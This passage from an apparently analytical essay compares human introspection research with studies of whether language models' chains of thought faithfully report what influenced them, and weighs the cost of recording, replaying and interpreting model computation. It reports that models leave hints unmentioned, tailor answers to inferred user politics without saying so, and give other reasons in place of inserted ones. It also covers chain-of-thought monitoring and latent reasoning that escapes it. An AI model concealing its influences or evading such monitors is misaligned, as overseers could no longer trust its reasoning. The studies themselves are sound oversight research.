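A model's measured faithfulness depends heavily on how faithfulness is defined. Young's main figures come from a Claude model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any chain of thought that contained certain telltale phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. It put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%, apparently because nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor but only about half treated his opinion as a reason for the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares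 three methods on cases from the same data and warns that the figure depends on the method chosen. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness should therefore not be taken too seriously, but even by the most generous count, models leave many influences unmentioned.

Models acknowledged some influences more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Maier's participants also tended to overlook the hint that had helped them.

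People who use these models often see only the final answer, which leaves out much more than the chain of thought does. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases where the model had followed a hint, such words appeared only in the chain of thought. They appeared in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. The search was crude because it counted words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which could easily appear by chance in a long chain of thought. Also, no one had asked the models to list their influences in the answer. The result shows that a short answer is a poor record of what affected it, but it's weaker evidence that the models knew what had affected them.

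### Influences a model has to infer

In practice, hints can be harder to notice than one about a professor. A model that works as someone's assistant may pick up their views from emails or notes and adjust its answers to suit them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 downloadable models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model received information about the user's politics, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as browsing history. This information arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a software tool, such as a search of the user's files.

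The researchers counted how many chains of thought included an explicit decision to tailor the answer, among answers that matched the user's preference. In all 15 models, this decision appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference than when it received a summary. It also appeared less often when the information came from a tool, even though the wording was identical. This second gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across the models. The 11 models that took a separate test each identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time, so the models weren't simply failing to understand the raw material.

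An answer can also match a preference by coincidence. Each issue had just two sides, and the models matched the preference only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. The researchers excluded cases where the model had taken a firm side without the information, but that doesn't rule out coincidence in the rest. So in some cases where the chain of thought didn't mention tailoring, the model may not have tailored its answer.

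Even so, models seem to be better at reporting an influence that someone has already put into words. People, similarly, may report the influence of listed features well but miss that of something unlisted, such as a dim hallway.

### Asking for the reason afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, came closer to the choice blindness experiments. They asked three models for lists on which one item almost always appears, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the chain of thought, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave that item out. In one version, the reason for avoiding Einstein was that he was human and the writer hated humans, and in another it was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name.

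After the insertions, items that normally appeared in more than 99% of lists appeared in only 7% to 44%, depending on the model and the inserted reason. This is good evidence that a chain of thought can affect the answer. The researchers then asked the model why it had left the item out, and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Gave the hateful reason | Gave the milder reason |
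|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Otherwise, the models typically gave a more scholarly reason, such as a wish to cover a variety of fields. The epilepsy patient P.S. explained his choice of a shovel with similar fluency.

Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment, but the models may have been guessing. Some chat systems delete a model's chain of thought before the user's next message, in which case the model could no longer read the inserted sentence. At least one reply did refer to the hidden reasoning, so the model could apparently still read it in that case. The researchers also seem to have asked the question after every list, including those that contained the item. That would lower the percentages, particularly for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the item most often.

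Across the two columns, models gave the milder reason between 4 and 14 times as often as the hateful one. If lack of access to the inserted text were the only obstacle, both reasons should have been about equally hard to report. Training discourages models from writing hateful things, perhaps even when they accurately describe what the model just did. Low rates of disclosure can therefore reflect what a model has learned not to write as well as what it is unable to report.

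### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Tests with hints mostly measure what models mention without being asked. To find out what models can report, researchers need to ask direct questions whose answers they can check. They also need to rule out answers based on general knowledge, as Nisbett and Wilson insisted for people.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without responding to it. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models could, as it should if it can introspect. But in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues point out that a model could do this by silently working out its response and then describing it. Similarly, someone can predict that she will say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France without knowing how she produces that answer.

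Plunkett and colleagues, who include Adam Morris from the homes experiment, adapted that experiment for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth, who was buying a flat. Each option had five attributes, and they gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. In new choices, the models followed weights that correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones.

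The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They gave the models examples of correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tried new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
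| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models couldn't have guessed random weights from common sense, and they couldn't see their earlier choices when they answered. So they had learned something about the preferences that they could both act on and describe. Practice with only 50 correct reports made them considerably more accurate about preferences it hadn't covered.

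Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether this counts as introspection. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught it the statement that Macbeth likes low ceilings, which it could then repeat without examining how it chooses. The homes experiment left a similar doubt about people. Plunkett and colleagues' experiment also lacked observers like those Morris used with people. The original models did badly at guessing the weights, but they had never seen the characters' choices. A fairer comparison would be with a second model that had read all those choices and tried to work out the weights. For the new characters, common sense could explain much of the accuracy even before practice.

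In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to test whether a model can detect its own internal state without inferring it from text. He found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing added, it never reported one. The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model must have had some access to its own altered state.

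That access was unreliable, however, since the model missed about four out of five injected concepts. Later that year, Ely Hahami and colleagues got a similar success rate from a much smaller model, but it did far worse when they changed the wording of the question or asked it to pick the concept from a list. Noticing an injected concept also requires less than tracing a line of reasoning does. Even Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know some of the contents of their minds, and Lindsey's test doesn't measure whether a model knows how such contents arise.

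### How far the likeness with people goes

Researchers have now given models several of the tests that psychologists gave people, with similarly mixed results.

| Question | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Do they mention what changed their answer? | Shoppers denied that position had influenced them | Acknowledged about 40% to 90% of hints, depending on the model |
| Can they explain an outcome that the researcher brought about? | Most explained a choice they hadn't made | Usually gave some reason other than the inserted one |
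| Can they report their weights? | Average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for homes | 0.50 and 0.54, rising to about 0.75 with practice |
| Do they know more than an outsider? | Reported their weights better than observers could | Predicted their own responses better than other models could |

The correlations for people and models in the third row aren't strictly comparable. Those for people are averages of how well each person ranked nine attributes of one kind of choice, while those for models combine 100 kinds of choice with five attributes each.

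We should also expect some likeness because models learned to explain themselves from text that people wrote. A model trained on human explanations would tend to explain itself as people do, even if its own workings were nothing like theirs. The likeness may therefore come from copying, or from a shared difficulty in tracing one's own reasoning. The model that wrongly claimed to carry the 1, for example, would have been unlikely to make that error if it had never read about arithmetic.

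Copying may not fully explain the resemblance, though. Šekrst argues that training turns a chain of thought into a "social object", shaped by what counts as an acceptable explanation. Mercier and Sperber believe that human reason-giving evolved under much the same pressure from listeners. If both accounts are right, people and models resemble each other partly because audiences reward both for reasons that sound good and can seldom check whether those reasons reflect how the answer was reached.

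Showing that an explanation is more than a plausible story takes special evidence. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) proposes that when a model explains people's decisions, the evidence should rule out a system that only predicts the choice and then makes up a plausible story about it. The same standard works for models' explanations of themselves. The account of carrying the 1 fails it, because a system making up a plausible story would have given the same account. The reports of random weights do better, because a plausible story would not have included those weights unless the model had learned them.

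These results give little support to premise 6, but they do show that a system can misdescribe its own reasoning without having evolved, competed for food or needed to deceive a rival. Training rewarded these models for good answers and acceptable explanations, but mostly not for accurate self-reports. That fits the weaker evolutionary claim, that people lack access to much of their reasoning because such access wasn't worth having. It's also a reason to doubt that opacity must have been useful in itself, since it can arise without being selected for.

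But a premise about limits needs evidence that something prevents better access, and these experiments mostly measure what models do without any training in self-report. When Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report on themselves, accuracy rose quickly. Nobody knows how much such training could improve accuracy, or whether it would work for the steps of a calculation as well as for preferences. The models in that study also date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of the best that current systems could do.

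Someone else can trace a model's reasoning even if the model doesn't understand it. The model that added 36 and 59 gave the wrong account of its method, yet researchers recovered at least part of the real one from its activations. Psychologists can't do this for a person who explains why she chose a flat. But the work is still slow. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, while a reasoning model's chain of thought may run to thousands.

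## What does a readable record cost an artificial system?

Engineers can save a language model's activations and run the model again, so outsiders can have a complete record of how it reached its answer even if the model can't consult that record. Engineers can also measure the time, storage and computation the record takes. This lets them test premise 3, that more tracking reduces speed, much more directly in machines than in people.

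### Recording ordinary programs

Programmers already use deterministic replay, which saves a program's inputs and regenerates its steps from them. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) measures how much this slows a computer down, using rr, a tool that Mozilla adopted for debugging the Firefox browser. rr's developers timed five tasks on a laptop. In this table, 1 means normal speed and 2 means the task took twice as long.

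| Task | Recording | Replaying | Log per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying files | 1.49 | 0.72 | 19.03 MB |
| Testing web forms in Firefox | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.79 MB |
| Testing network software | 1.57 | 1.23 | 6.85 MB |
| Running a JavaScript benchmark | 1.79 | 1.56 | 0.08 MB |
| Building a program with eight parallel jobs | 7.85 | 11.93 | 15.82 MB |

The parallel build slowed down the most because rr runs only one thread at a time so that it can later replay the threads in the same order. Confining the build to one processor core slowed it by a factor of 3.36 even without recording. The build also started 2,430 processes, most of them brief, and rr's time-saving shortcuts take effect only after a process has started running.

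Without those shortcuts, rr interrupts a program whenever the program asks the operating system for something, and copying files took 24.53 times as long as normal. With them, it took 1.49 times as long. The slowness of one recording method is therefore weak evidence that recording must be slow. The same caution applies to brains, because the estimated number of extra spikes also depended heavily on how the brain would encode its record.

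The developers say storage has not been a concern for rr's users. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019), which proposes a rival tool, describes rr's logs as quite large. Both descriptions are reasonable, because an hour of logging would take about 0.3 GB at the lowest rate in the table and 69 GB at the highest.

The developers also record rr while it replays another program, which they have found useful for debugging. They seldom try to record rr while it is recording. The reason is that if rr has failed to record a program, it is even less likely to succeed in recording both itself and that program, and not that recording itself would lead to an infinite regress.

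### Saving a model's activations

Tools like rr can't simply be applied to language models. Most of a model's arithmetic takes place on graphics processors, or GPUs, and rr blocks programs from using those directly. Engineers can save the activations instead. A rough estimate of the storage needs three numbers:

*layers × numbers passed on by each layer × bytes per number*

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe small research models from OpenAI, most of which have 8 layers that each pass on 2,048 numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from 2024, has 126 layers that each pass on 16,384. At two bytes per number, one token takes

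*8 × 2,048 × 2 = 32,768 bytes*

in the small model and

*126 × 16,384 × 2 ≈ 4.1 million bytes*

in the large one. Saving the numbers computed inside each layer as well would multiply these figures by more than ten.

At 4.1 MB per token, the record of a 10,000-token chain of thought takes up 41 GB. An engineer investigating one suspicious answer can easily store that. But a server that writes 50 tokens a second for each of 100 users would produce about 74,000 GB an hour, and few companies would keep all of it.

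Engineers wouldn't have to store the activations if they could rerun the model exactly. Llama 3.1 chooses each token from a list of about 128,000, so a token takes 17 bits to store, and 10,000 tokens take about 21 kB. With that text, the settings and one copy of the model, an engineer could regenerate all 41 GB of activations.

Developers already save some activations because doing so makes models faster. As a model writes, it keeps certain numbers from earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pair of Chinese language models that can store some of these numbers on disk and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. The designers also reduced how much the models keep, and for a text of a million tokens, the larger model keeps only 10% as much as its predecessor did. They did this to save memory and computation, not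 to keep the model ignorant of its past. It is therefore a small engineering parallel to the weaker evolutionary claim that extra access wasn't worth having.

### Running the same model twice

Rerunning a model exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A server usually processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. A model can therefore give different answers to the same question depending on how many other people are using it.

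According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause in 2025 and wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but took 61.5% longer to answer.

*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, LMSYS's software for running language models on servers. In one test, normal operation produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the repeatable mode always produced the same one. LMSYS reports that better engineering reduced the repeatable mode's average slowdown to 34.35%, with a range of 24% to 55% depending on the length of the text and the software used. It recommended the mode mainly for debugging.

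Some operations can slow down far more than the average. *CoRun* (2026) found that multiplying two grids of numbers, a basic operation, could take 36.2 times as long with repeatable routines. On a shared server, one user's need for repeatability can also slow everyone else down. In one case described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single such request forced the whole group of requests into the slower mode and cut the server's output by 56%. Both papers propose ways to reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* lets the model run at full speed, then checks its work with a repeatable method and redoes any part that differs. *CoRun* groups requests so that most of the ordinary fast routines give repeatable results.

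Repeatable modes also don't always produce identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two widely used ones, including SGLang's, by processing the same text in different ways and comparing the model's scores for every possible next token. Three of the four set-ups matched every time on Llama 3.1 8B, but none did on Gemma 3 4B, another small model. A tiny difference in the scores often won't change which token the software picks, but it means the rerun is no longer an exact record of the original run.

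Qin and colleagues wrote software to run models and used a computer to check a proof that it always gives the same output for the same input, under stated assumptions about the hardware and other software. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but was slower than the usual non-repeatable software. The proof for its main part ran to 64,952 lines, compared with 14,043 lines of working code. The proof doesn't cover moving a model to a different kind of chip, so anyone relying on replay would have to preserve the original set-up as well as the text.

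Some developers accept the slowdown for reasons unrelated to explanation. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Often one program generates the answers and another trains the model. If the two programs round numbers differently, the model learns from answers slightly different from those it would have given. *CoRun* notes that such mismatches can harm training, and *DeepSeek-V4* uses repeatable routines in both programs to avoid them.

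### Making the computation understandable

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that even a perfect copy of a model's activations is not enough for an explanation, because someone has to summarise them and put them in context. An explanation may not need to list every activation. Physicists explain how water flows with equations that ignore individual molecules, and an explanation of a network may likewise work best at a higher level of description. Too much detail also overwhelms people, so as models grow, explanations have to leave out a larger share of what happens inside them.

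Gao and colleagues tried to build networks whose details people could follow directly. In an ordinary network, nearly every number in one layer affects nearly every number in the next, through connections called weights. The researchers trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. They gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without hurting its performance. The parts that remained, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

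The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. At the end of the quoted text, a later layer locates the opening mark and copies its type. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day understanding each one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights in such models can be understood individually, unlike those in ordinary models.

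Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to use. This is partly because modern GPUs are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. The H100, a common GPU, can do about 989 trillion operations a second that way but only about 60 trillion of any other kind. Special chips would help, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models could never fully catch up, because each remaining weight would need its own wiring. They don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

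These figures are for one way of making a model readable, and more efficient ways may exist. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between their activations. When they changed the part of a sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. If this worked on a larger scale, a company could keep using a fast model and run the slow one only to study it. So far the researchers have tried it only on two simple tasks in a four-layer model.

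Even sparse models were harder to follow on more complex tasks, where concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other jobs. The researchers acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description could capture.

### When the simple model is good enough

When data come in a table with meaningful columns, such as age and income, a simple, readable model often predicts about as well as a complicated one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions and then try to explain them. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predict whether someone will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system whose formula is secret.

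In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of readable model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tables of data. Much like the textbook method in the homes experiment, the readable models gave each feature a score and added up the scores. But they could use a curve instead of a fixed weight, so an extra room might matter more in a small flat than in a large one. The researchers concluded that a readable model doesn't have to be less accurate on this kind of data.

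Newer opaque models may have reopened the gap. Also in 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Rudin's argument also doesn't extend easily to language or photographs, because nobody has listed the relevant features in advance. A readable model of how people choose flats could include a column for the commute, but it would miss a gloomy hallway unless someone had added a column for lighting.

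### Written steps that do part of the work

A model can use its chain of thought as scratch paper, which can extend what it is able to work out. A person tracking five cups as someone else repeatedly swaps them can do it easily by writing down the new order after each swap. A language model that has to answer at once has only a fixed number of layers in which to work out the effect of all the swaps. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that no such model can do this correctly for every possible series of swaps, however long the series is.

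In a standard language model, later tokens can draw on numbers computed for earlier ones, but only in higher layers than those that produced them. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a token the model has written. To do a calculation that needs more consecutive steps than its layers allow, the model therefore has to write some intermediate result into its text.

Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under idealised conditions, a language model that can write *t* intermediate tokens can do anything a Turing machine (a simple general-purpose computer) can do in *t* steps. In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues tested small models on problems like the one with the cups, and found that writing out steps made them far more accurate. The theory shows only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments suggest that training sometimes finds them.

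Premise 3 is misleading for such problems. A model can't do the reasoning without writing out the steps, so it couldn't do the same reasoning faster by skipping them. Recording the reasoning therefore takes almost no extra work.

But the theory doesn't require the steps to be readable. A model could write the order of the cups in its own code and get the same benefit. In practice, models seem to write mostly in ordinary language. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had another model judge whether a person could follow the chains of thought of several leading models, and whether these contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The leading models did well on both. However, a chain of thought can pass this test without being faithful, since a reader may be able to reach the answer by steps the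 model didn't use. Emmons and colleagues also warn that their method isn't designed to catch a model that is deliberately hiding something.

Words added only for the reader slow the model down, because it runs through all its layers for each token. For example, if a model needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem and 200 more to make its working clear, it will take roughly 20% longer.

### Reasoning without words

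Some researchers have tried to save that time with latent reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps in its activations without writing them out. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the last layer's numbers straight back into the first layer instead of turning them into a token. They tested it on GPT-2, a small, old model, and compared it with a version trained to write its steps.

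| Test | Written steps | Latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 42.9% correct, 25 tokens | 34.1% correct, 8 tokens |
| Simple logic puzzles | 98.8% correct, 93 tokens | 99.8% correct, 9 tokens |
| Logic puzzles that need more planning | 77.5% correct, 49 tokens | 97.0% correct, 14 tokens |

Latent reasoning used far fewer steps in every test, but it made the model noticeably worse at mathematics. It helped most on puzzles with many possible paths. The researchers suggested that a latent step can keep several possibilities open, whereas a written step usually commits the model to one. A latent step can also carry much more information. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a token holds at most 17 bits, while the list of numbers the model uses to choose it takes up 262,144 bits.

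Writing fewer steps doesn't always reduce computation. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model with 3.5 billion weights that can repeat some of its layers many times before it writes each token. More repetition improved its reasoning, but at the highest settings it used about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights. Written steps also remained useful for training. Coconut's training started with written solutions and gradually replaced their steps with latent ones, and the model did much worse without this preparation.

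*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models of this kind limit what outsiders can see, even if nobody trains them to hide anything. Engineers can save latent steps as easily as any other activations, but instead of reading sentences, they would have to interpret lists of numbers, which is slow and uncertain work. The early results suggest that written steps slow some kinds of reasoning. But those results come from small models and conflict on accuracy, so they don't show how much a leading system would gain by giving up written steps.

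### How much slower, and how much more fragile?

Premise 3 holds for some artificial systems but not others. The measured slowdown depends mostly on whether the record must be understandable or only recoverable, and on whether the system would have produced it anyway.

| System | What people can recover | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Program with little parallel work | Every step, by replay | About 1.5 to 1.6 times as long |
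| Program with many parallel jobs | Every step, by replay | About 8 times as long in one test |
| Language model in a repeatable mode | Its activations, by rerunning it | 24% to 55% longer in one set of tests |
| Sparse language model | Small circuits that people can follow | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Language model that writes its steps | An account of the reasoning, which may be unfaithful | Little extra if it needs the steps, more if it doesn't |
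| Simple model of tabular data | The whole calculation | Often none |

A brain would have to use its own cells to record its reasoning, but an engineer can store an artificial system's record on a separate machine, or rerun the system only for the few answers that someone has questioned.

There is much less evidence about premise 4, that tracking makes a system more fragile. Minsky's worry that probing a system may change it applies to some computer programs. The developers of rr sometimes run a program one instruction at a time and log its state at each step, and they note that this can make the bug they are looking for disappear. Copying a network's activations after it has computed them shouldn't have this effect, because copying doesn't change them.

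One of the sparse models had a weakness that readability doesn't seem to have caused. The model had to decide whether a list in a program needed one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it estimated how deeply the brackets were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They realised that a long list would dilute the signal, and the model did make mistakes on long lists. They also fooled it by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed when tested on long lists.

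Readability made the flaw easier to find, which could help an attacker as well as an engineer trying to fix it. But this is a single example, and the researchers weren't trying to measure fragility. To test premise 4 properly, researchers could take readable and ordinary models that do equally well on familiar problems, give them the same unfamiliar or misleading problems, and compare how many mistakes each makes.

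## How much tracing should designers of artificial minds build in?

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. A woman applies for €20,000 to open a bakery. The model reads her application and bank statements, writes a chain of thought, and recommends refusing the loan. A loan officer then makes the final decision.

The applicant will want to know what she could change to get a different answer, and the officer needs to know whether to trust this recommendation. If the software misread something, the bank's engineers need to find out where. A regulator may ask whether the system treats foreigners worse than other applicants. One record is unlikely to answer all these questions, and designers have proposed several different kinds of tracing.

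### Judging machines as we judge people

The simplest option is to accept that the system is opaque and check whether its recommendations are good. Banks have long treated loan officers this way. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent people are. They quote a remark that a well-dressed applicant has a better chance than an unshaven one with a human credit checker. A loan officer would probably not give the applicant's appearance as his reason, and he may not know that it influenced him.

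Zerilli and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by its physics, by its design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, people accept that explanation without asking about her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should usually stay at this level of beliefs and desires, and describe how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result. In one of their examples, a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They want stricter standards when more is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides.

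In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces this argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. This is a somewhat stronger claim than the original, since Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation and doubt only that explanations should describe a system's inner workings. The second premise is also less plausible than the first, because human opacity is a poor reason not to make a machine more transparent than a person if engineers can easily do so.

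The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh made a similar reply in 2022. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the aircraft's nose down. Engineers needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor, not just that the system "believed" the nose was too high. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and redesign an algorithm far more easily than a brain, and so are more responsible for what it does.

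The loan system could fail in the same way. It might read a blank salary field as an income of zero when the applicant left it blank because she is self-employed. "Your income is too low" would faithfully state why the system refused her, but it wouldn't show her or the officer that the software had made a mistake.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks have no reasons that anyone could put into ordinary words. A program that recognises dogs might rely on the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's. Any translation into familiar terms would be an approximation, and nobody could be sure it was faithful.

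The two sides mostly have different readers in mind. Zerilli and colleagues are right that a description of the network's layers wouldn't help the loan applicant. But an engineer often needs one, and can get it for a machine, though nobody could get the equivalent for a loan officer.

### Running the decision again

Algorithms can be more transparent than people, though Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued this. The bank can simply give the system the same application with one detail changed, whereas a loan officer can't repeat his decision like this. If the system recommends approval when the applicant's monthly debt payments are €300 lower, her debts affected the original recommendation.

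Reruns also help answer a more sweeping objection. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) imagines a mortgage system that considers a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that included all of them, with the network's weights, would be useless to the applicant, while one that mentioned only the top one or two would be inaccurate, since the rest also contributed. He concludes that some decisions can't have an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

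His argument relies on a fact about compression. There are 1,024 different strings of ten 0s and 1s but only 1,023 shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can shorten every ten-digit string without giving at least two of them the same shorter version. Similarly, no method can shorten the full record of every possible decision without losing information. But this doesn't show that the records of loan decisions can't be shortened. The applicant is also asking only whether she would have got the loan with lower debts, not for the full record. A one-word answer to that question can be completely accurate however complicated the network is.

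Reruns can still mislead. Suppose the system refuses anyone who has recently missed two payments or who earns less than €1,500 a month, and the applicant falls into both groups. Changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, so someone who tested one detail at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Testing pairs of details would reveal that both do. A hundred details make 4,950 pairs, which a computer can work through. But no one can test every combination, because there would be more than 10³⁰ even if each detail had only one alternative value. Language models can also give different answers to identical questions, so the bank might have to run each version several times.

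Checking results is harder still. The bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. A system that wrongly turned down bakers could therefore run for years without a visible mistake. The bank could detect such mistakes by lending to a small random sample of the people its system would refuse, though it would have to accept some bad loans.

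### A record at each commitment

A bank that wants more than results could have its system record its reasoning at the most important steps. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose requiring a record before a system's reasoning can have any lasting effect, such as saving a memory or approving a plan. Each record would include the claim, the kind of reasoning it requires, the evidence, any tests, whatever is missing, and the verdict. They compare this to a flight recorder, which lets investigators find out why an aircraft crashed but plays no part in flying it.

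The loan system's chain of thought could then be untidy, but the system would have to complete a record before its recommendation went into the applicant's file. People with irregular incomes may miss more payments, which is a correlation. Predicting that this applicant would keep up with a smaller loan requires different evidence, because it is a claim about the effect of an action. If the record distinguished the two kinds of claim, the officer could see whether the system had evidence only for the correlation.

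Chang and Chang illustrate their proposal with an invented flood rescue. A prediction program assigns high confidence to a route, although its own scores indicate that the situation is unfamiliar. Because of the record, the system holds the plan back, requests a drone observation, and approves a different route. Chang and Chang haven't yet tested whether such records improve decisions.

Recording selectively also makes human review more practical. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) observes that reasoning traces are "usually too long for human review". Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a day and each chain of thought runs to 7,500 words. At 250 words a minute, reading them all would take 500 hours, or more than 60 people working full-time. Reading a 150-word record of each application would take ten hours.

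Lotz and Wenzel describe a system for cancer doctors that ties each intermediate step to a named source, so a doctor can check one step without reconstructing the whole line of reasoning. The bank's records could likewise link "irregular income" to the relevant lines of the applicant's statements. But Lotz and Wenzel warn that people tend to confirm an automated system's decisions rather than question them. A short, tidy record could make it easier to confirm a decision without questioning it.

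A more basic weakness of selective records is that someone has to choose in advance what they include. If spelling mistakes in the applicant's letter contribute to a refusal, a form with no field for spelling won't show it. The same model also writes the record, so the record may give convincing reasons for the refusal that aren't the ones that led to it. The bank can partly make up for this by saving the application, the version of the system and the tokens it chose. Engineers could then rerun the decision if someone complains.

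### Knowing when to doubt

A system might also reason better, and need less checking, if it could recognize when its methods were likely to fail. Psychologists call the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking metacognition. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, consider it the main thing AI systems lack. They define machine metacognition as a system's ability to model its own computations and use that model to improve later ones.

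They think wise people use metacognition to look for missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and reject results that make no sense. In one of their examples, a world-class heart specialist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. The specialist can realise that she lacks the facts for this diagnosis without knowing how she makes diagnoses.

The loan system may have learned mainly from salaried people, but the baker has been self-employed for eight months. If the system detects that her case is unusual, it can pass her application to the officer without a recommendation. Minsky's B-brain likewise needed little information to supervise another part of the mind.

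The bank has to decide how doubtful the system should be before it does this. Suppose a wrong recommendation has probability *p* and costs *L*, and a careful review costs *k* and always catches the mistake. Review is worthwhile when

*pL* > *k*

If a wrong refusal costs the bank €500 in lost profit and a review costs €25, the system should refer any refusal with more than a 5% chance of being wrong for review. If the bank also counts a €5,000 loss to the applicant, the threshold falls below 0.5%.

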